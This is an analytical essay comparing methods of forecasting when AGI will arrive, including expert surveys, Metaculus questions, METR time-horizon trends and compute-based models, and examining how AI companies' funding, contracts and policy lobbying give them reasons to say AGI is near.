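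HLMI has to cover physical work and cost less than human workers, so it is harder to achieve than the institute's AGI in those two respects. Yet the researchers in AI Impacts' survey expected HLMI in 2042, earlier than the panel expected AGI. The definitions can't explain the earlier date. It seems that either the two groups disagree about the technology or the methods of questioning them differ enough to hide what they agree on.

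The panel also forecasts its own future opinion, which gives a question a clear way to be settled but makes the forecasts easy to misread. In the comments on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a reader describes how the institute corrected an earlier report after a critic called titotal objected. The report had presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would *say* that events most resembled the rapid scenario. An expert could predict that while being sure that the rapid scenario would not happen, if they expected about a quarter of their colleagues to mistake slower progress for it.

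Individual panel members have fairly stable views. In 2025 and again nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. About 74% stayed within one point of their first answer. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If the panel members had been making up numbers, their answers would probably have changed more, though they may also have remembered their first answers.

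Their short-range forecasts were less accurate in the spring. The institute asked about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At a success rate of 80%, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. Within three weeks of the survey opening, the record had made more than four-fifths of the rise that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

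In another 2026 post, on the future of AI research, the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but how much earlier is unclear. AI has advanced fastest in software tasks, while the panel's AGI has to outperform strong professionals in every desk job.

### Metaculus

Metaculus has run two well-known questions on AGI since 2020, and forecasters can revise their answers at any time. The question on "weakly general AI" requires one system to do four things:

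- pass a Turing test of the kind set for the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas
- do as well as the top quarter of candidates in the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam
- learn to explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play

The question on the "first general AI system" has harder criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, average 90% accuracy on exam questions across many subjects, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

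Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait on these questions shrank from about 50 years to about five by 2025, even where the criteria include robotics. Forecasts have since moved less, and sometimes to later dates. In spring 2023, just after GPT-4 appeared, forecasters expected weakly general AI in about 2026. By 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters. For the harder question, the median was about 2031 at the end of 2024. In July 2026 it was October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters, so the expected wait was still about six years.

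Forecasters may have moved to later dates without thinking that AI has slowed down. Language models have long been able to do the exam-like parts of the weaker question, so its date now depends heavily on an old video game and on a Turing test modelled on a contest last held in 2019. A forecaster could expect AI to transform office work next year and still answer 2028, because people may not bother to run the remaining tests. Precise criteria make it possible to settle a question, but they can also make its date depend on something that hardly matters.

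### Short questions and long ones

Forecasting platforms often publish their record on closed questions, and Metaculus has a good one. Most of those questions closed within months or a few years. Levermore found no evidence that such skill carries over to forecasts decades ahead, and there is a mathematical reason not to assume that it does.

Suppose AGI has a 6% chance of arriving each year, but a forecaster says 1%. On a one-year question, the expected penalty in the Brier score is the square of the error, 0.05² or 0.0025, which is too small to notice without a great many questions. Over thirty years, the forecaster's figure implies a 26% chance of arrival (1 − 0.99³⁰), while the true chance is 84% (1 − 0.94³⁰). The error grows from 5 percentage points to 58, and the penalty to about 0.34.

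Forecasters can build an excellent record on short-term questions by predicting that little will change, without understanding what drives change in the long run. Points give them little incentive to forecast accurately about 2060, since few will still be on the platform to collect their score. One unexpectedly good model can also settle many AI questions at once, so a hundred resolved questions provide fewer than a hundred independent tests.

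In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a repost of their earlier essay with a new introduction, Narayanan and Kapoor warn readers not to treat an unvalidated probability as the output of a validated method. Their warning is about extinction, but it also applies to forecasts that put AGI several decades away, since no one has validated a method for making them. Narayanan nonetheless advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and considers it extremely valuable.

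### How much the answers rule out

A small poll from October 2026 widens the range of answers further. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). It defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Some 22% said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Yet 52% also said that reaching it will take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% of respondents must have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it either exists or will arrive within five years. Some might expect the breakthrough very soon, but anyone who said that AGI already exists and still needs one contradicted themselves. With so few respondents, the poll is best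 taken as a sign of how loosely people use the term.

Median dates therefore run from 2028 to 2098, and some researchers think AGI has already arrived. Much of that range comes from differences in definition and wording. Surveys, platforms and models have all moved towards earlier dates, which Sarma and colleagues find reassuring, and they call these methods independent. The methods are less independent than that, because the people involved read the same news, try the same chatbots and see one another's forecasts. The same shift would have occurred if they had all overreacted to ChatGPT.

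Even so, the answers differ from what people with no idea would give. If every year from now to 3000 were equally likely, the chance of AGI before 2040 would be about 1.4%. The forecast of the median expert on the institute's panel, whose dates are among the later ones, implies a chance of about 20% by 2039 and about 40% for after 2065 or never. Anyone who is sure that AGI will arrive by 2030, or that it won't arrive before 2065, is therefore claiming to know much more than these groups do, and needs evidence that the groups lack or have misjudged.

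## Forecasts built on measured trends

Instead of asking people when AGI will arrive, a forecaster can calculate a date from measurements. Such calculations nearly always combine a quantity that someone has measured for several years, the rate at which it grows, and a threshold at which the forecaster expects AGI. If the quantity is now *q*, doubles every *d* months and has to reach *T*, the wait in months is

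*d* × log₂(*T*/*q*)

The threshold, *T*, is usually the weakest part of the forecast. People can repeat a measurement they doubt, and a change in the growth rate shows up in new data within a year or so. But no data show which value of *T* corresponds to AGI, because nobody has seen a machine reach AGI. Because the forecast date depends on the logarithm of *T*, a threshold that is ten times too low makes the forecast only 3.3 doublings too early, but thresholds can be wrong by much more than a factor of ten.

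### Computing power and the brain

The most influential forecast of this kind in the early 2020s was a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020, which people usually call "biological anchors". Newer methods have largely replaced it. Cotra forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her measured quantity was the computing that goes into training one AI system, and her calculation went roughly like this:

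1. Take an estimate of how much computing a human brain does. Cotra used about 10¹⁵ operations a second, from a report by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith.
2. Use biology to guess how much computing it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020. The lowest of her six guesses, or anchors, came from what one brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest came from what all nervous systems did over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹.
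3. Give each anchor a weight and combine them into one probability distribution.
4. Lower the requirement year by year as algorithms improve.
5. Project how much computing the richest project could buy each year.
6. For each year, find the chance that the affordable amount exceeds the required amount.

That chance reached 50% in about 2050.

The lowest and highest anchors are seventeen powers of ten apart. If the computing used for training kept doubling every six months, the pace that Korinek reported, it would take 28 years to rise from the lowest to the highest. The date therefore depended heavily on the weights Cotra gave the anchors, which she chose by judgement.

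In 2022, Ajeya Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised her probability of its arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%. One of her main reasons was that she had lowered the threshold, because she now thought that AI good enough to do much of AI research would soon lead to the remaining capabilities. The revision did not rest on any new evidence about how much computation brains do.

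Yudkowsky had attacked the whole approach in an essay of December 2021. He argued that brains and computer programs use computing so differently that the amount a brain needs can't be used to estimate how much a program needs. By analogy, he said, nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with the 20 watts a brain uses. He also cited an estimate from 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec calculated that a machine would need about ten trillion operations a second to match a person, and expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator passed it in 2002, but nothing like AGI followed.

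Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra, replied that the anchors were more useful for setting rough bounds than for picking a year. That is a fair defence of the report, but not of its 2050 median. Training runs have since passed the lowest anchor, which is the amount of computation a brain does while growing up. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training run at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some twenty times that amount. Cotra gave this anchor only 5% of the weight, so passing it hardly refutes her forecast.

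### How METR measures a time horizon

Most recent forecasts start from METR's time horizon instead. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve of the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The AI system may finish such a task in far less time.

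METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that AI systems nearly always succeeded at tasks that take people under four minutes, but rarely at tasks that take more than about four hours. The length of tasks that systems could complete, called their time horizon, had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was still more than six months over the full series, but only 89 days for models released since 2024. A seven-month doubling time means growth of about 3.3-fold a year, and an 89-day doubling time means about 17-fold.

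A post about that release, *METR Time Horizons*, put the current growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the speed to reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies can increase this kind of training quickly only while it uses a small share of their computing power.

The estimates for the best models are also very uncertain. METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, which is eleven months of progress at the fast rate and more than two years at the slow one. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limits of its abilities. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of a preview of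 Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more, and warned on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), after adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), citing figures from The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That rate is again tenfold growth a year, so the predicted slowdown has not appeared yet.

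### From sixteen hours to a working year

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the highest value METR's older tasks could support. A working month (about 167 hours) is then 3.4 doublings away, and a working year (about 2,000 hours) is 7.0 doublings away. The table gives the wait in years at three doubling times. The rows for 80% success start from 3.1 hours, METR's figure for the Mythos preview at that success rate.

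| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling in 89 days | Doubling in 4 months | Doubling in 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working month, 50% success | 3.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| A working year, 50% success | 7.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| A working month, 80% success | 5.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| A working year, 80% success | 9.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| Ten working years, 80% success | 12.7 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

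Changing the doubling time multiplies the wait by up to 2.4, and changing the threshold multiplies it by up to 3.7. More data will help to settle the doubling time, but not which threshold, if any, amounts to AGI. The November figures give a similar answer to the middle of the table. They start from a 50% horizon of 40 hours, so a horizon of one working year is 5.6 doublings away, which at 3.6 months each means the summer of 2028.

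Even the latest date in the table is in 2033, so someone who accepts METR's measure and expects the trend to continue can't get to 2060 by choosing a stricter row. Anyone who forecasts 2060 would have to argue that the trend will break, or that no length of task on this scale amounts to AGI.

Reliability may be harder to reach than the table suggests. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% success a low bar and complains that METR publishes nothing for 95% or 99%. Those figures can be roughly estimated from METR's curve. If a system has a horizon of 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%, then *k* is about 0.85, and the system would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about four minutes or less. The curve is least trustworthy that far from its middle, because a few faulty tasks can spoil a measurement of 99%. But many jobs need that level of reliability for hours at a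 time, unless somebody checks the work.

### Whether the tasks resemble work

The measured quantity has problems too. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people, and that its tasks differ from real work in ways METR itself lists. A computer can score the tasks automatically, they involve no other agents, and a mistake rarely ruins the result. Such tasks also suit reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures, but these are concentrated in programming and mathematics, so progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

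METR's November update tested models on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anyone who converts a time horizon into a date for AGI assumes that judgement will improve along with coding, or that AGI does not require it.

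Some companies have begun to publish how their systems perform on real research tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from these records that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates extrapolated from METR's measure were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap may arise because METR timed skilled people who were new to the task, and a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, the extrapolated estimates would be three or four times as long as Naam's.

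The same records show rapid improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better in October on the longer tasks than in March on tasks half as long, so the horizon at that level of success more than doubled in seven months. Naam's 16 minutes is compatible with OpenAI's 46%. Success on real work falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a curve like METR's, drawn through the two October figures, reaches 80% at about a quarter of an hour. Naam finds slower growth at the 80% level, where the AI Futures Project and others had expected very fast growth.

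Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic difficulty that no scale of AI capability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may take a much larger improvement in ability than going from 100 hours to 200, or a much smaller one. A straight line on METR's chart therefore shows that the horizon has grown steadily, but not whether ability has.

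### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed forecasts based on METR's data. It published its first model in April 2025 with its *AI 2027* scenario, which predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred so far. It gave much of the weight in that model to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

If the first doubling on such a curve takes 4.5 months, the infinitely many later doublings take 40.5 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years. The starting horizon therefore makes little difference to the forecast. A system with a horizon of 15 minutes needs 13 doublings to reach a working year, which takes about 34 months. A system with a horizon of about one second, a thousand times shorter, needs 23 doublings but only 41 months. On an ordinary exponential curve, the second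 system would be almost four years behind the first instead of seven months.

In June 2025 titotal, the blogger who later caught the error in the Forecasting Research Institute's report, published a long criticism of the model. He argued that METR's data did not support the accelerating curve, that the curve fitted earlier AI systems badly when extended backwards, and that it produced early dates almost regardless of the inputs. Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the published description. He defended the curve on other grounds, arguing that an AI able to do every task people can do would have an unlimited horizon, which an ordinary exponential never reaches. He also thought that doubling the length of a task should require less extra skill once tasks are already very long.

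Lifland's argument is a reason to expect some acceleration eventually. It doesn't show when the acceleration will begin or whether each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before or 2% less, and the forecast dates depend on both. At the end of 2025 the group replaced the model with one that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one did.

The newer model forecasts several milestones before anything that resembles AGI. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" would make the company's human researchers dispensable in the same way. The next milestone is AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task. The model used METR's horizon to set how much effective computing (computing adjusted for better algorithms) an automated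 coder requires.

In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). New measurements led him to shorten his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At one doubling every four months, this cut alone brings the date forward by about six months. The cut may be sensible, but he did not derive the one-year figure from a measurement.

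By August the group called this a serious weakness. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which horizon, if any finite one, corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", which is how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. The forecast extrapolates the gain over normal speed, so if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and doubling it makes them twice as fast. Uplift is closer to what the forecasters care about than a horizon measured on a test, but much of the evidence for it comes from programmers' own estimates, and the forecasters still have to choose the level of uplift at which the extrapolation ends.

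The latest forecasts date from 10 November and are much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. Their methods produce these dates:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
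|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Trend in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic did the most to change the minds of Lifland and colleagues, who convert it into the 1.7-fold figure. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They then discarded the simulated runs that didn't match and took the median of the rest. This is a legitimate way to learn from a surprise if the model is basically right. However, the February date then comes from fewer than one in 25 of that version's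 runs, and such a large surprise is also evidence that the model is wrong in a way that filtering can't fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion, and they warn that they published quickly and may have made mistakes.

The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them rely on information from the same company. thezvi thinks the group moved in the right direction, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

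### Multiplying the steps

Trend models of this kind barely account for wars, shortages or new laws. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and OpenAI research engineer Ted Sanders base their forecast mostly on such obstacles. They define transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below the cost of human labor, and that is already in use on a large scale. They list ten things that must all happen by 2043 and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

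| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
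| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The usual objection is that this method makes almost anything look unlikely. If a forecast has ten steps, each needs a probability of about 79% for the chance of all ten to reach 10%. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about even odds at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination the next summer. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably much stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the fifth should be well above even. People who multiply probabilities tend to forget this and to leave out other routes to the same result.

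Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise the objection themselves and deny that it applies to their forecast. They kept the steps general so as not to exclude other routes, and they adjusted for earlier successes. For instance, they assume that a world with AGI would build chip factories far faster than today's world does, but would also run a higher risk of war. It is hard to check whether these adjustments are large enough, because the later steps take place in a world that nobody has seen.

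Their lowest number, the 16% for running costs, comes from an estimate that a brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times the figure Cotra used. They conclude that today's chips are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. On Carlsmith's estimate, that gap would disappear. Raising the 16% to 90% lifts the total only from 0.4% to about 2.2%, so a reader who accepts their other numbers still ends up with a low probability. But the running-cost estimate has the same weakness as biological anchors, because it turns a very uncertain estimate about brains into a requirement for machines.

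Their definition also accounts for much of the difference between their forecast and the AI Futures Project's. An AI that replaced every office worker in 2030 at $40 an hour, with no robots, would not meet that definition.

### Which signals to trust

In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues find real predictive value in trends in computing power, which follow from the economics of hardware, and in capital investment and scaling laws. But they find precise dates highly sensitive to definitions and methods. The formula at the start of this section shows why. Computing power and investment help to forecast *q* and *d*, but a forecaster can be right about both and still be decades off because of *T*.

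Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to test the influential models as rigorously as climate models are tested, and to compare their predictions with events. They also suggest that governments watch for specific developments that would force a rethink, without first agreeing on what counts as AGI. Examples include the automation of more than half of AI research and AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks. If METR's horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from a working week, it will reach two weeks in about March 2027 at 50% success, and some months later at 80%.

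## What companies gain from saying AGI is near

Anthropic and its rivals gain if people believe that AI is about to transform the economy. In November 2026, Anthropic set a new price range for its initial public offering on the same day that the AI Futures Project published its latest forecasts, which rely partly on information from Anthropic. The timing is not evidence that the information was wrong.

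### Raising money

Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange, on 19 November. Investors bought about 980 million shares at $83 each, which raised a record $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and three chip companies invested another $26 billion privately. Several of these companies sell Anthropic the chips and computing it runs on, so they gain from its spending as well as from its success.

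At that price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may still have to issue. That is 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, equal to thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

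OpenAI is losing far more, with an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. It filed for an IPO in June 2026 and now plans to list in the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by 1 December it was struggling to raise up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. The lower valuation is about 36 times the $35 billion in revenue OpenAI forecasts for 2026, but only about 12 times the $105 billion it has told investors to expect in 2027. The company expects to burn $85 billion in 2028 even if sales double that year, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*.

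A company trying to build AGI can be worth much more if investors believe it is likely to succeed. Suppose an investor thinks OpenAI will be worth $500 billion if AI remains an ordinary software business, and $5 trillion if OpenAI builds AGI first. If the investor gives the second outcome a 10% chance, they would value the company at $950 billion (0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 5,000). If a persuasive forecast raises that chance to 25%, the valuation rises to about $1.6 trillion, although OpenAI's products and customers haven't changed.

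It is hard to tell how much of the real valuations depends on AGI. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year rose from $2.5 billion in 2025 to $33.2 billion in 2026. An investor who expected only a few more years of fast growth might pay $83 a share. Investors also paid attention to the accounts. In October, some cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event, according to *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026).

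Safe Superintelligence is a clearer case. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and two colleagues launched the company in June 2024, saying that "superintelligence is within reach". By April 2025 investors reportedly valued it at $32 billion. It had no product to sell, so they were paying for the founders' reputations and the forecast.

Anthropic's own plans also rely on very capable AI. Its prospectus, which describes the offering to investors, sets out a plan for "closing the loop", or having Claude develop better versions of Claude. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi considers this the company's core business plan. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage it. In the passages quoted in Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, the company is more cautious about what will follow. Without committing to a date, it writes that AI "could"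 help to cure cancer and "could" evolve beyond people's ability to understand and control it.

### Staff and customers

Few people know how to build leading AI models, and companies pay them largely in shares. If a forecast that AGI is near makes those shares look more valuable, it also makes a job offer more attractive, at no immediate cost to the employer. Employees can sell their shares fairly quickly. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation, and Anthropic's employees, apart from the founders, could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading.

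Forecasts may also appeal to researchers who want to take part in something historic. On 30 July 2025, while Meta was reportedly offering some researchers more than $100 million each, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a public letter that "developing superintelligence is now in sight". It is unclear whether the letter recruited anyone, since the money alone could explain why people moved. Talk of imminent AGI may put off researchers who find the idea frightening, unless the company persuades them it will be more careful than others.

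Saying that AGI is near can help companies sell AI by making customers afraid of falling behind. IBM surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 2025, and 64% said that the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. They also said that only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the return they expected. IBM sells AI services to such executives and may want them to worry about falling behind, but the second finding is unlikely to help its sales.

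A warning can have the same effect as a sales pitch. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI might eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Although this alarmed workers, an employer could take it as an estimate of how much Claude, Anthropic's AI model, might save on wages.

Selling through fear only works for long if the product is good. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of its large clients have no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. A client who buys out of fear and is disappointed can leave, so fear explains first purchases better than it explains continued revenue growth.

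### Asking governments for help

When the White House collected advice for a national AI plan in March 2025, Anthropic replied that it expected systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. In the same reply it asked for 50 gigawatts of new electricity supply for AI by 2027, about a tenth of average American demand, and for tighter controls on chip exports to China. The requests depend on the forecast, because a government that expected such systems in 2055 would have no reason to add so much power in two years.

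OpenAI's reply also combined talk of AGI with requests for relief from the AI laws of individual states and for freedom to train models on copyrighted work. It warned that China was catching up. That November its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government should "backstop" the company's spending on chips and data centres, which would have left taxpayers with some of the risk. She later withdrew the remark (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO, the latest in a stream of possible AI mega-sales*).

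The companies got much of what they wanted from the government, but probably not because officials believed that AGI was near. In July 2025 President Trump ordered faster permits for data centres, and in December he ordered a campaign against state AI laws. Between the two orders, his AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had turned out to be wrong. An administration can favour data centres because it wants to beat China and attract investment, even if it doesn't expect them to lead to AGI.

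Companies can also use the same forecast to argue for opposite policies. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that AGI is close. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation.

### The AGI clause

For several years OpenAI had an unusually direct reason to say that it had built AGI. Microsoft first invested in the company in 2019 and received rights to its technology, excluding any AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. OpenAI presented this exclusion as a safeguard that kept AGI under the control of its non-profit parent, but it also let OpenAI cut off Microsoft, its largest investor, from new systems by declaring that it had built AGI.

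The $100 billion test came from a later agreement, in 2023. According to The Information, OpenAI only needed systems *able* to earn that sum, the most its early investors were entitled to receive. *Wired* later reported that the contract called this "sufficient AGI" and required Microsoft to approve any finding that OpenAI had reached it, while the board kept its separate power to declare AGI under the charter's definition.

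The profit test is a poor measure of intelligence, since a mediocre system with a monopoly could pass it and a brilliant system that competitors copied within a month might fail. The test was also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public statements. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", but at about that time the company was reportedly telling investors to expect no profit until 2029.

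| Terms agreed in | Who could establish that AGI existed | What Microsoft would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Rights to AGI and later technology |
| 2023 | OpenAI's board, or OpenAI with Microsoft's approval under the profit test | Rights to AGI and later technology |
| October 2025 | An independent panel of experts, after OpenAI declared it | Its share of OpenAI's revenue, access to research methods |
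| April 2026 | Nobody needs to | Nothing |

Until 2026, OpenAI stood to gain if AGI came early, and Microsoft if it came late. Their public statements often matched these interests. In February 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said he would look for much faster economic growth instead. His test is sensible for anyone interested in the economic effects of AI, but it would also have preserved Microsoft's rights for years after OpenAI had a system that met its charter's definition of AGI.

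Elon Musk, who was starting a rival AI company, had his own reason to want AGI to arrive early. When he sued OpenAI in February 2024, he claimed that GPT-4 was already AGI and that Microsoft therefore had no right to it. Almost no AI researchers would have agreed. A court has since ruled that a later version of his lawsuit was filed too late, and Musk's lawyer plans to appeal.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft kept the clause but required an independent panel to verify any declaration of AGI, taking the decision away from OpenAI's board. If the panel verified one, Microsoft would still keep its rights to models and products until 2032, but it would lose its share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20%. OpenAI forecast revenue of $105 billion for 2027, which would make that share $21 billion for the year. OpenAI therefore still had a strong financial reason to want AGI declared early.

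OpenAI and Microsoft changed their terms again in April 2026. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a capped share of revenue through 2030, regardless of its technological progress, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. The new terms also let OpenAI form alliances with Amazon and Google, as Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided* reports. If Altman announces before the end of the year that OpenAI has built AGI, as he predicted to TIME, the announcement will no longer free OpenAI from paying Microsoft, though it could still help him sell shares.

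### What the law lets a company predict

American law does little to discourage optimism about AGI. Courts treat vague optimism, such as "We are building the future of intelligence," as *puffery*, meaning talk so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it. But a claim like "Claude did 80% of our engineers' work last quarter" is a statement of fact, and a company that knowingly makes a false one to sell shares commits fraud, whether or not the shares trade on an exchange.

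A dated forecast falls somewhere between these. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Omnicare* (2015), investors can sue over an opinion in the documents a company files to sell shares if the company didn't sincerely hold it, if it contained a false fact, or if the company left out facts about the opinion's basis and so misled a reasonable reader. Suppose a company wrote in a prospectus, "We believe we will build AGI by 2028." It would not be liable just for being wrong, but investors would have a case if its own forecasters had told the board to expect 2040 and it had not disclosed this.

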